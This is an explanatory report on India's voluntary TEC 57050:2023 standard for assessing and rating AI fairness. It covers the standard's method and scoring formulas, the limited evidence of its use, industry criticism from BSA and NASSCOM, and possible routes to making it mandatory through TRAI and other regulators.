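# India's TEC standard for AI fairness: uptake, reception and criticism

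## What is the TEC standard, and what does it ask an organisation to do?

The TEC standard is a voluntary Indian procedure for testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system for bias and rating its fairness. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical and standards arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, published it as a 55-page document, TEC 57050:2023, "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems". An organisation that follows it answers a questionnaire about how bias might enter its system, chooses numerical measures of fairness and the limits they must stay within, then tests the system and reports the results.

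Bias of this kind usually starts in the records a system learns from. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) cites an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from the CVs of past hires, who were mostly men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool favoured men for technical jobs. Gender in that case is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic across which an assessor compares a system's outcomes. Other protected attributes include race, age and caste.

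### Why a telecom body wrote it

TEC normally works on telecom, and OpenGov Asia describes it as India's recognised standards-setting organisation for telecom equipment, networks and services. Hiring and lending are well outside that field. When TEC first asked for public input in 2022, it pointed out that AI was spreading through healthcare, agriculture, finance, defence and transport, and that government bodies were using it to deliver public services, according to Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems*. This is a reason to have a standard, but not a reason for TEC in particular to write it.

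Part of the explanation is probably Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official who was lead author on the 2022 paper that cites the Amazon case. The paper is dated 19 January 2022, about five weeks before TEC opened its consultation, and already contains the two summary measures that the standard later adopted. Agarwal also co-wrote the other technical papers this section draws on, so most of the detailed published description of the standard comes from people close to it.

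Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) make a telecom argument in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. They expect sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks to rely on AI to allocate capacity and route traffic, so a biased system could leave some regions or types of device with worse access. But the standard is general, and nothing in its method is specific to telecoms.

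### From consultation to final text

The consultation ran from 22 February to 8 March 2022, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, an entry in a policy tracker. The government's own notice, the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) initiates fairness assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), bears the date 25 February. TEC called the assessment voluntary from the start, as LatestLY's *TEC Seeks Inputs for Norms to Address Ethical, Social, Legal Issues* shows. Its questions were basic ones. NASSCOM (2022), the trade association of India's software industry, lists them: how to classify AI systems for assessment, what types of bias to look for, which fairness metrics companies already used, and how to handle code and training data. (A fairness metric is a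 number that measures how far a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups.)

A draft, numbered TEC 57050:2022, followed at the end of 2022. NASSCOM (2023) says it was issued on 29 December, but the file name in the link given by the software industry group BSA (2023) has 27 December. The draft started from the broad ethical principles of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and TEC accepted comments until 13 February 2023, according to NASSCOM's *Public Policy* (2023). NASSCOM and BSA both sent comments. TEC issued the final text later in 2023.

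### What kind of system it covers

The standard concentrates on supervised learning from tabular data. In supervised learning, developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes. Tabular data comes in rows and columns, like a bank's file of loan applications. This description fits a credit-scoring model but not a chatbot, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2025 to extend the standard to images, free text and large language models. The standard already mentions other kinds of data and learning. Under the standard, the right test also depends on whether the assessor can see inside the model fully, partly or not at all.

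### The bias-risk questionnaire

An assessment begins with a questionnaire that sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias. The standard distinguishes three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from inequities in the training data, technical bias from choices in design or training, and emergent bias from using a model in new conditions. A lender might face all three: old records that reflect past discrimination, a badly chosen input, and a move into a district where applicants have different working lives.

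The risk level helps determine what test data the organisation needs, how varied that data must be and how much risk is acceptable. In the phrases BSA quotes, the draft singled out systems that could substantially harm people's safety and security, that significantly affect their eligibility for benefits, or that aim to correct existing social biases.

A fuller picture of the questions comes from Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, which describes an open-source tool of that name from IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, for carrying out the standard's tests. The tool groups its questions into seven domains:

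- the data, including how people collected and labelled it
- the model and its training
- the pipeline and infrastructure
- the interface, and whether it puts up barriers for some groups
- deployment, where live data may drift away from the training data
- human oversight
- the system from end to end

Nishpaksh rates each domain on a five-point scale, while the 2025 account of the standard has three levels. A team that uses ordinary methods and focuses mainly on performance, without paying particular attention to bias, gets the middle rating. To be rated "very low" risk, it has to counter bias at every stage.

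The checklists in a related paper, *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), dated a week before TEC issued the draft, illustrate the kind of individual questions involved. They are separate from the standard's questionnaire, and cover matters such as whether a dataset covers all sections of society, how old it is, whether the people labelling it understood the problem, and how the developers decided how much bias to tolerate. An organisation can answer most of these questions only if it kept notes while building the system.

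### Choosing metrics and thresholds

Next, the organisation picks fairness metrics that suit its use case and sets a threshold for each, the largest gap between groups it will accept. Agarwal and colleagues give statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference as examples. Both compare a privileged group (S = 1) with an unprivileged group (S = 0). In the formulas below, Ŷ is the model's decision and Y is the actual outcome. For both, 1 means the favourable result.

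Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) makes the comparison only among people whose actual outcome was favourable:

EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)

Zero means parity on either measure. The order of subtraction varies from paper to paper, which affects the sign and nothing else.

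A hypothetical bank tests a loan model on 200 past borrowers, 100 men and 100 women, whose repayment records it already has.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid the loan | 60 | 70 |
| Model approves, among those who repaid | 48 | 42 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 30 |
| Model approves, among those who defaulted | 10 | 6 |
| All approvals | 58 | 48 |

The SPD is 0.48 − 0.58, or −0.10. For the EOD, the model approves 48 of the 60 men who repaid (0.80) and 42 of the 70 women who did (0.60), a gap of 0.20. A third metric in the 2022 paper, equal mis-opportunity difference, compares approval rates among the people who defaulted, which are 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women, a gap of 0.05. The women in this example repay more often than the men, but the model rejects more of them. SPD alone would show the difference in approvals but not the difference in repayment, because it takes no account of who repaid.

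The metrics also suit different situations. In their 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues warn against using statistical parity where groups differ for a legitimate reason, such as the difference in breast cancer rates between the sexes. Equal opportunity avoids this problem but requires many past cases with known outcomes. They therefore calculate SPD on the training data, using the recorded outcome Y in place of Ŷ, and EOD on the trained model's predictions, whereas Nishpaksh calculates both on predictions.

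The 2022 paper uses a threshold of 10 per cent either side of the ideal value and suggests a narrower one where bias is intolerable. For comparison, it cites the American four-fifths rule of 1978, under which a hiring process has an adverse impact on a group if its selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the bank used that rule, its model would pass, since 48 is about 83 per cent of 58.

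### Testing and the report

To test the system, the assessor runs it under a range of scenarios and compares outcomes across the protected attributes, both before and after deployment. The 2022 paper proposes a more detailed procedure for certifying AI systems. The assessor lists the protected attributes, decides which group is privileged for each, and sets the tolerance band. The assessor then checks the training data, runs the model on test data, checks its predictions, and finally calculates the summary scores. The paper recommends repeating the certification periodically because a system that keeps learning can pick up new biases in use.

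The standard also covers the presumably common case where the developer will not share the training data. The assessor then skips the training-data check and tests the system on data that is close to unbiased, so that any gap in the results points to bias in the system. The certificate should state that the check was skipped.

The draft standard included a "fairness evaluation outcome report". Nishpaksh, whose designers aligned its output with TEC's certification template, produces a three-part report: a summary with the model's details and risk category, a table of sub-scores with a composite risk score, and a detailed analysis containing every answer, chart and finding. The developer or an outside auditor can use Nishpaksh.

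### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

Several metrics for each of several attributes soon add up to a page of numbers. The standard condenses them with two measures from the 2022 paper. For each metric, take the gap g between its value and its ideal value, which is 0 for a metric that subtracts one rate from another and 1 for a metric that divides them. The Bias Index of a protected attribute is the square root of the mean squared gap across its n metrics:

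BI = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n]

The Fairness Score of the whole system combines the Bias Indexes of its m protected attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + BI₂² + … + BIₘ²) / m]

A system with no measured bias has a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. Squaring the gaps removes their signs, so a gap in favour of women counts as much as an equal gap in favour of men. It also gives large gaps extra weight.

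The bank's model has gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 for gender. The mean of their squares is 0.0175, and the square root of that, about 0.13, is the Bias Index for gender. If the bank also finds a gap of 0.10 between urban and rural applicants on all three metrics, the Bias Index for residence is 0.10. The mean of the two squared indexes is 0.01375, and its square root is about 0.12. Subtracting that from 1 gives a Fairness Score of about 0.88.

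Under the 2022 paper's tolerance band, a Bias Index of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased and a Fairness Score of 0.9 or more counts as fair. The loan model scores just under 0.9 because of gender. But if the bank adds a third attribute on which it finds no gap, the score rises to 0.90 and the model passes, though it treats women exactly as before. The Bias Index for gender would still show the problem, which is a good reason to read the indexes along with the score.

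Nishpaksh differs from the 2022 formula in how it measures each gap. Prakash and colleagues measure from the value that a "baseline fair model" achieves, whereas the 2022 paper and the 2025 account of the standard measure from the ideal value. Under the Nishpaksh definition, a model that matched a biased baseline would have a Bias Index of zero, so the same system could receive different ratings under the two definitions.

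The 2022 paper tested its measures on three public datasets, using five metrics for each attribute. One dataset was American census records from 1994, which the model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The Bias Index was 0.19 for race, 0.31 for gender and 0.49 for marital status, and the Fairness Score was 0.65. Resampling the data to balance it for marital status raised the score to 0.89, as one would hope.

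The other two datasets are less reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues find gender bias in a set of German credit records and no significant gender bias in a set of health insurance customers, yet the insurance data gets the worse score, 0.888 against 0.896. The cause is disparate impact, the only one of the five metrics that divides one group's rate by the other's. In the insurance data, about 10 per cent of women and 14 per cent of men have the favourable outcome. That gap is 0.03 when measured as a difference but 0.25 when measured as a ratio, which is large enough to outweigh the other four metrics. Without the ratio, the insurance data scores 0.98 and the credit data 0.90. These figures make it hard to accept the paper's claim that the Fairness Score can compare different systems even when their assessors have used different metrics.

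## Who has used the standard?

No company, telecom operator, ministry or public agency is known to have published a TEC fairness rating, report or certificate. A web search for TEC certificates and ratings and a search of news about the standard found none. The searches did not cover government tenders, TEC's own website or the websites of Indian operators and ministries, so a rating may exist there, and some public buyer may have asked for one. Evidence of government support for the standard is much stronger, and includes funding for a free tool that runs its tests.

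### Companies and telecom operators

People close to the standard have written about it without naming an adopter. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, traced AI fairness in India from national policy down to certification as a case study, but named no organisation that had tested a system. In January 2026 Prakash and colleagues wrote that practical tools for applying the standard "remain largely absent". They added that organisations trying to comply, especially in telecoms, often have no automated way to do so, but they named no such organisation. Their citation for the shortage of tools is the standard itself, which dates from 2023 and cannot show what existed in 2026. They were presenting a new tool, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage but no obvious reason to leave out an adopter. They tried the tool on a well-known American dataset, not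 on a system in use.

Some firms may have used the standard privately. It allows organisations to assess their own systems, and a firm that does this voluntarily can keep the result to itself. Agarwal and Nene observe that AI developers in general run internal checks but rarely issue certificates based on them. A bank whose loan model scored 0.88, just below the 2022 paper's pass mark, would have little reason to publish the result.

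TM (2026), a Malaysian telecom company, announced in March 2026 that it was the country's first operator certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An Indian operator with a good TEC rating would presumably want similar publicity, so the lack of any announcement counts a little against widespread use. But the comparison is loose, because ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's management of AI and does not score a particular system for fairness.

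India's compulsory testing of telecom equipment did not cover fairness either, at least as of 2025, when *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* proposed adding it. Operators may soon have more reason to look for a fairness test, because the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has drafted a framework that includes classifying their AI by risk, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026).

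### Government bodies

OpenGov Asia lists governments among the standard's intended users, along with businesses and non-profits. Indian government bodies have many systems they could test. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), from the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, describes an attendance app that Assam used to find and remove 400,000 "ghost students" from its school rolls. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal whether such a system wrongly flagged real pupils from one community more often than those from another. But no TEC rating has come to light for this app or any other government system.

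TEC has reused the standard's design. Agarwal and Nene write that the fairness standard serves in India as a benchmark for standards on other aspects of AI, and that TEC is developing one on robustness "along similar lines". TEC took comments on the proposed robustness standard until 15 December 2024, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. Like the fairness standard, it would be voluntary, and it would cover AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure.

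### How the government paid for Nishpaksh

Nishpaksh came out of a partnership between TEC and IIIT-Delhi. OpenGov Asia reports that the two signed an agreement to build tools for assessing the risk of bias and a framework for certifying AI systems as fair. IIIT-Delhi's Centre for Artificial Intelligence was to lead the work.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) provided the money through its IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme. In October 2024 the mission selected eight projects on responsible AI, according to the government broadcaster News On AIR (2024). A list from the government's Press Information Bureau includes a project by IIIT-Delhi and TEC to develop "a three step certification process" for fairness, and domain-b's *IndiaAI mission selects 8 projects to promote ethical AI* gives the project's name as Nishpaksh. TEC is also a partner in two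 of the other seven projects, one on privacy in machine learning and one on testing large language models. Its partner in the second is Amrita University, with which it signed a separate agreement on responsible AI, according to SMEStreet's *TEC and Amrita University Join Forces for Responsible AI Innovation*.

The grant was probably small. According to the ministry's figures in the Standing Committee's report, the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the mission has ₹20.46 crore (about ₹205 million) of the total ₹10,371.92 crore. That is 0.2 per cent of the budget, the smallest share of the mission's seven parts, and it has to cover guidelines and self-assessment checklists as well as the projects.

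Agarwal and Nene argue that public money was still a significant incentive, because free fairness toolkits already existed and another one might not have been financially viable. This is a fair argument for the grant, but it also means that Nishpaksh's existence is not evidence of demand from companies.

Officials have promoted both the tools and the standard. Outlook Business reported in *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing* that the head of the IndiaAI Mission said at the Semicon India 2025 conference that the government's tools were for anyone building an AI application. Mathew reported in *India leading in drafting global standards for responsible, trustworthy AI* that Niraj Verma, a senior official at the Department of Telecommunications, cited the standard while claiming that India leads the drafting of global standards for trustworthy AI. Neither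 statement shows that anyone has tested a system.

### Views and downloads on AIKosh

The closest thing to a usage figure comes from AIKosh, the government's platform for AI resources, which lists Nishpaksh among its toolkits. The table compares Nishpaksh with the fairness module of the Responsible AI Toolkit, using data shown on the site on 17 November 2026.

| | Nishpaksh | Responsible AI Toolkit, fairness module |
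|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,100 | 125 |
| Downloads | 4 | 17 |
| Views per download | 275 | about 7 |
| Probable listing date | 29 January 2026 | 23 October 2025 |

The listing dates are estimates based on timestamps in the site's image file names. If they are right, Nishpaksh had been listed for about nine and a half months and the other module for nearly thirteen. The other module's longer listing might help explain its lead in downloads, but Nishpaksh had far more views in less time.

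Nishpaksh had almost as many views on AIKosh as the other eleven toolkits combined, which had 1,181. Seven of the eleven had more downloads than Nishpaksh. The most downloaded had only 58, so few developers seem to get their software from AIKosh.

Downloads are a weak measure for other reasons too. IIIT Delhi also offers the full source code on GitHub, a code-sharing site where many developers would look first, and AIKosh's counter would presumably miss copies taken there. Searches did not find the GitHub repository, so this report has no figures for its activity. A single download could also represent use across a whole bank or a brief look by one student.

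An organisation can also follow the standard without Nishpaksh. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are free and already calculate common fairness metrics. Agarwal and Nene note that the existing open-source tools lack the Bias Index and the Fairness Score, but a team could add these two short formulas in a spreadsheet. Both toolkits are also among the suggested materials for an exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which students spend two to three weeks auditing a system such as an Indian lending platform or hiring tool.

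Some visitors to AIKosh may have had systems that Nishpaksh can't assess. It works only on supervised models that use tabular data, whereas the other module's description includes language models and images. Even so, 4 downloads from 1,100 views on AIKosh do not suggest strong demand. The figures suggest that people have heard of the tool, but they do not show whether anyone has completed an assessment.

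### Certification

The IndiaAI project was meant to produce a certification process, but India also needs organisations to issue the certificates. In 2025, Agarwal and Nene described this part of the Indian system as "evolving". Certification based on the standard and Nishpaksh was under discussion, and there were proposals for leading universities to set up fairness assessment labs that would test systems on a voluntary basis. They thought universities would be less likely than other auditors to have corporate conflicts of interest, and that the labs might need government policy support to get beyond the early stage.

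They thought self-certification needed outside oversight. They also found few independent schemes for certifying AI fairness anywhere, so India could not simply copy an established model. Their main example was CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineering body IEEE that assesses AI systems against ethical criteria.

The visible progress in 2026 is the release of the tool Nishpaksh. Prakash and colleagues write that users can "obtain fairness certification" with it, but it produces a report, which a developer can generate alone. The tool could save an auditor a lot of work, though no university lab or other body is known to have authority to certify systems under the standard.

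IIIT-Delhi would be an obvious candidate to carry out third-party audits. An official at its AI centre described academia as an impartial partner for TEC, according to OpenGov Asia, and the university would have the independence such an audit requires from, for example, a bank whose loan model it tested. But IIIT-Delhi built Nishpaksh with TEC on a government grant, so it would be less well placed to judge whether the standard's method was at fault.

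### Other standards bodies

Part of the standard may spread through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. Agarwal and Nene report that an ITU study group was drafting a recommendation on how to evaluate conversational AI, including voice chatbots, and that the draft listed the Fairness Score and the Bias Index as measures of fairness. The recommendation would bring these two formulas to an international audience, but not necessarily TEC's questionnaire or the rest of its procedure.

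Conversations with voice chatbots are also very different from tabular data. An assessor would first have to decide what counts as a favourable outcome in a conversation. It could be a correct answer, in which case the assessor would compare how often speakers with different accents receive one. Agarwal and Nene's paper is the only source found for the listing. There is no evidence yet that the ITU has approved the draft.

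Indian firms may soon have a second national document on AI bias. On 15 February 2022, a week before TEC opened its consultation, the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, asked for comments on an Indian version of ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI (*Draft Indian Standard in Wide Circulation*, 2022). It apparently did not complete the adoption, because it issued a new draft of the same text in September 2025 (*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, 2025). The new draft was open for comments until 30 November 2025, and it is not clear whether the Bureau has since adopted it.

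The ISO report overlaps heavily with the TEC standard. It describes techniques for measuring and assessing bias at every stage from data collection to use, and Agarwal and Nene treat it as the international counterpart of TEC's document. The TEC standard adds a rating and a template for reporting it. Companies can use both, but one that sells abroad may prefer the ISO report because foreign customers are more likely to recognise it, and one that wants a single score for an Indian audience has a reason to choose TEC's.

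The Bureau of Indian Standards also proposed, in *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2025), to adopt a companion ISO document on how to reduce bias that a developer has found. Nishpaksh does not yet offer such guidance, although IIIT Delhi plans to add it. A firm with a poor Fairness Score might therefore need the ISO document or similar guidance to work out what to do next.

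### Who writes about the standard

The telecom official Avinash Agarwal is an author of much of the favourable literature, including the technical papers on the standard and on Nishpaksh, and the five-layer framework he wrote with Nene. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2025 proposal to extend the standard, two of the three authors give TEC as their affiliation, and the third works at a defence institute. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that IndiaAI funded the Nishpaksh work.

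The papers also draw on one another. Prakash and colleagues cite the 2025 proposal when they argue that India needs its own auditing tool, and they take their two summary scores from the 2022 paper. The number of publications therefore overstates how many researchers have examined the standard and approved of it.

Prakash and colleagues call the standard "a pivotal instrument for AI governance" but give no example of an organisation that has used it. One co-author also belongs to the department responsible for the standard. That affiliation matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check, but it matters more for judgements of the standard's importance.

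## Is anyone required to use the standard, and should they be?

No Indian law or regulation appears to require anyone to use the TEC standard. Even BSA, which objected to much of the December 2022 draft, described it as voluntary. Agarwal and Nene wrote in 2025 that India had no AI-specific laws. Nothing in the standard prevents a bank from ignoring it, or from continuing to use a loan model that scored poorly when tested.

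A voluntary standard can later become compulsory if a regulator orders the firms it licenses to follow it, or if a public buyer writes it into a tender, which binds the winning supplier by contract. BSA read the draft as suggesting that regulators in certain sectors might require organisations to obtain certificates from third-party auditors, and said this would undermine the voluntary approach.

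TEC issued the final text on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia (2024), but it is unclear whether that text kept the passage about regulators. Agarwal and Nene say that it includes certification processes, but that does not mean anyone has to go through them. Whether the passage survived may matter less than BSA feared, because regulators such as the central bank get their powers from legislation, so TEC cannot give them the authority to demand fairness certificates or take it away. At most, the passage invited them to use authority they already had. No opinion from an Indian law firm or policy group on whether anyone could enforce the standard has come to light.

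### What BSA asked for

BSA's members include Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, which sell AI products and would have to submit to any audits. In a letter to Avinash Agarwal at TEC on 27 January 2023, BSA supported the draft's aim but asked for large changes to the method.

BSA wanted the standard to apply only to high-risk systems. It contrasted speech-to-text tools, which it considered low-risk, with AI in an operating theatre. But a transcription tool that makes more mistakes with some accents does little harm in a note-taking app and much more if an employer uses it to score job interviews. BSA itself said that risk depends on the use, so someone would have to classify each use. A firm that classified its own products would have a reason to call them low-risk.

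BSA's complaint about scoring is stronger. The draft accepted that the right fairness metric depends on context, yet it prescribed how to score and test for bias. BSA expected this to add costs and require complicated compliance checks, and thought TEC should instead list the factors to consider in choosing a metric. The 2022 paper's own results give reason to doubt that the prescribed formula makes ratings comparable, which is the obvious argument for having a fixed formula.

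BSA also asked for separate duties for developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. A developer can describe the training data but usually can't see what happens after the sale. The deployer knows how staff use the system and what customers complain about. If a bank bought a loan model, the supplier would answer the questions about data, and the bank would answer the questions about live use.

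BSA also asked TEC to align the standard with international ones and to address the whole life of a system. It found the draft's definition of machine learning too brief, pointed TEC to two international standards for a better definition, and warned that a domestic standard inconsistent with those used elsewhere could deter AI development in India. It noted that the draft mentioned the "AI lifecycle" without explaining it, and recommended its own framework for managing bias as a guide.

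### What NASSCOM asked for

In March 2022 NASSCOM told TEC that fairness was too unclear a concept for anyone to prescribe standards, even voluntary ones. Eleven months later NASSCOM welcomed the draft, because industry needed uniform metrics. It still doubted that one standard could work in every sector, and proposed that TEC, the regulators and industry test the draft sector by sector.

NASSCOM suggested that TEC run trials with TRAI on telecoms, and with the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the securities regulator, SEBI, on sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can test products before launch. It also wanted TEC to check the draft against government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to let passengers through airports, and faceless assessment, which handles income tax cases without a meeting between taxpayer and official.

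These would have been useful tests because the two systems differ. Tax records come in rows and columns, which suits the standard. Digi Yatra works on images, so an assessor would first have to record whether the system recognised each passenger, then compare failure rates between groups. It is unclear whether any of the trials took place.

NASSCOM also raised the possibility of a label based on the Fairness Score, so that users would know more about a system before relying on it. A label would also need to show the Bias Index for each attribute, because the score alone can hide a problem like the bank's gender gap.

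NASSCOM's smaller requests included a glossary, worked examples and the removal of notes in the risk checklist that might prejudice the auditor. It evidently expected auditors to use the document, and its published summary, unlike BSA's letter, contains no objection to auditors.

### What TEC kept

TEC seems to have rejected most of BSA's main requests. The final standard is not limited to high-risk systems, and it still prescribes how to score, test and report. Organisations answer the risk questionnaire about themselves, which partly meets BSA's request for self-assessment, but the certification processes also allow outside auditors.

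The published descriptions of the final text do not show whether TEC separated the duties of developers and deployers, added examples for particular sectors or took up the idea of a label.

### Self-assessment or an outside audit?

BSA gave four reasons for preferring self-assessment to third-party audits:

- There was no global agreement on how to audit AI for bias. BSA quoted Andrew Grotto, a consultant and Stanford academic, who had concluded in November 2022 that "the AI audit ecosystem is immature, at best".
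- Auditors lacked guidance and tools, so the quality of their work would vary and probably depend on the price.
- No professional body trained or governed AI auditors.
- Auditors would handle sensitive personal data and might misuse it.

BSA's point about tools was weak even in 2023, because two of its members, IBM and Microsoft, had already released their free toolkits. Agarwal and Nene mention a training programme from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, that certifies individuals in AI quality. But the scarcity of fairness certification schemes supports BSA's view that the profession was young.

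The privacy objection is stronger. An auditor who tests for gender bias needs to know which applicants are women, and may need repayment records too. The auditor could reduce the exposure by skipping the training-data check, which the standard allows, or by working on the bank's own computers and taking away only the totals, but neither would remove the risk altogether.

Agarwal and Nene take the opposite view, arguing that self-certification without external oversight cannot ensure accountability or regulatory compliance. They do not mention BSA's letter, though it was addressed to Agarwal, and they offer no evidence that self-assessed systems are less fair. The case for their view rests mainly on incentives, because a firm assessing itself could choose its metrics, thresholds and attributes after seeing the results.

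An outside auditor helps with this only if the rules limit the choices. Otherwise the auditor might just confirm that the bank calculated a flattering score correctly. It seems sensible to combine the two positions, with self-assessment for most systems and independent checks for high-risk ones, the only systems BSA wanted the standard to cover. Independent checks would then cost less overall, and the few competent auditors could concentrate on the systems that do the most harm when they fail.

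### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The ministry that funded Nishpaksh also wrote the national policy on AI, the India AI Governance Guidelines. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in a note also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), gives 5 November 2025 as the date of issue and says an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. The Guidelines apply across all sectors and provide principles, recommendations and practical guidance for companies and regulators. The Press Information Bureau calls the approach "principle-based" and "techno-legal".

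It is unclear whether MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) cite the TEC standard. A citation in guidance of this kind would raise the standard's profile but would not by itself create a legal duty to follow it. The Guidelines could still affect the standard's future, because they give a new AI Safety Institute the jobs of drafting standards and testing systems for safety. The institute belongs to the same "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission that funded Nishpaksh, so it could adopt TEC's method without much difficulty, but it could also write a rival standard.

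In 2023 TRAI recommended legally binding obligations for high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people, according to the legal guide Legal 500. It also proposed a statutory authority to oversee responsible AI and regulate its uses. The government was still considering the recommendations, according to an undated report, *TRAI’s AI recommendations under government review*. Such an authority would be well placed to make a fairness test compulsory outside telecoms.

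The financial regulators could require the TEC standard sooner for lending and investment, because they already supervise the firms involved. It is not clear whether RBI or SEBI has referred to the standard in its own AI documents.

### TRAI's draft rules for telecom operators

The most concrete route to making the standard mandatory is in telecoms. On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. According to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), they are meant to apply the national Guidelines, whose principles include fairness and equity, to this sector.

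Each operator would need a board-approved AI policy and would review it at least once a financial year, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). A named officer would approve each system before use. The operator would also carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or changing a system. It would record and investigate every AI incident and report the serious ones to TRAI.

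EconoTimes does not mention the TEC standard in its account of the draft, and it is not clear whether the draft cites it. Even if it does not, the standard could become useful to operators, because a conformity assessment needs a benchmark and TEC offers a procedure for assessing bias that produces a report. Operators could choose another method, so they would have an incentive to use the standard but no duty to do so.

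The rule on accountability might have a similar effect on suppliers. Operators would be accountable for the outcomes of their AI "irrespective of whether AI systems are developed internally" or bought in, as Business Standard quotes it. This is nearly the opposite of the division of responsibility BSA wanted, at least where the regulator is concerned. An operator accountable for a supplier's model would have good reason to demand evidence of testing in the contract, and a TEC report could provide some of it.

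The draft's risk categories would not replace TEC's. TRAI proposes to sort systems by their importance to the network, their effect on finances and operations, and the possible consequences for consumers, whereas TEC sorts them by the risk of bias. A program that balances traffic between masts might be high-risk under TRAI's categories and low-risk under TEC's.

In the passage Business Standard quotes, TRAI describes bias as one of several risks to the resilience of telecom infrastructure. The passage closely resembles one in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, the 2025 paper in which Agarwal and Nene called for compulsory reporting of high-risk AI failures. Both list "unintended model behavior such as model drift" and adversarial attacks among the dangers, and both single out critical components. TRAI's drafters had probably read the paper, or both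 texts drew on a common source. If the drafters had read it, they are likely to know of the TEC standard too.

It is also unclear how binding the final document would be. News reports describe its provisions as mandatory, but TRAI calls them guidelines, while listing several of its other proposals as regulations or orders. Comments were originally due on 27 November, but TRAI's list includes an extension letter and still showed the consultation as open in early December. The draft sets no date for a decision.

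### Adding fairness to equipment tests

The 2025 telecom-law paper also proposed adding fairness to India's compulsory testing of telecom equipment, which TEC runs. This would be more direct compulsion than TRAI's draft, since equipment makers would face the test before a product reached an operator. It would presumably affect companies such as Nokia and Ericsson, which Business Standard says are building AI into networks. It is unclear whether the government has taken up the proposal.

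The paper argues that existing law leaves a gap because the Telecommunications Act, the data protection law and the rules of CERT-In, India's cybersecurity response agency, concentrate on cyberattacks and data breaches. An anti-spam system such as Bharti Airtel's might block legitimate messages without any attack or leak. The paper treats this as a problem of fairness and service quality, which security rules would not cover.

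Equipment testing would catch only some of the bias. A laboratory can check how a filter treats a prepared set of messages, but emergent bias may appear only when the filter processes messages from real customers in a particular region, with their own languages and habits. Equipment testing would also not cover hiring tools or loan models.

### What a legal duty would have to specify

One possible rule would be for TRAI to require operators to apply the standard to their fraud filters. Operators already use AI to prevent fraud. *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, warned about systems that wrongly identify legitimate customers as harmful. He also said that operators should assess risks and test models before deployment.

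If a filter wrongly blocked 2 per cent of honest customers in cities and 4 per cent in villages, honest villagers would be twice as likely to lose their service by mistake. But equal opportunity difference compares the shares who keep their service, 98 and 96 per cent, so the gap would be only 0.02, well within the 2022 paper's usual tolerance of 0.1. If the other metrics gave similar results, the filter would have a Fairness Score of about 0.98 and count as fair.

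An operator could set a narrower limit, but has no obvious reason to choose one that its own filter would fail. A rule requiring operators only to apply the TEC standard would therefore make them measure and report bias, but leave them largely free to decide how much was acceptable. To require fairness as well, TRAI would have to set the limits, and probably the metrics and the groups to compare.

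This is a good reason to run the sector trials NASSCOM asked for before making the standard compulsory. A regulator that tried it on a few fraud filters or loan models would learn which gaps occur in practice, what the tests cost and whether different assessors reach the same score. In the meantime, the regulator could require firms to report their results for high-risk systems without setting a pass mark. BSA's members might still dislike this approach, but it would avoid most of the problems they identified with prescriptive scoring and produce evidence for setting sensible limits.

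## Do its metrics capture unfairness in India, including caste?

Assessors can use the TEC standard to measure caste bias if they have data on caste and choose to use it. It is unclear whether the final text lists caste, religion, tribe, language or region as attributes to check. A 2025 summary of the standard by Agarwal and colleagues gives race, gender and age as examples of protected attributes. Gender and age matter in India as elsewhere, but Indian official records rarely classify people by race, while many record their caste.

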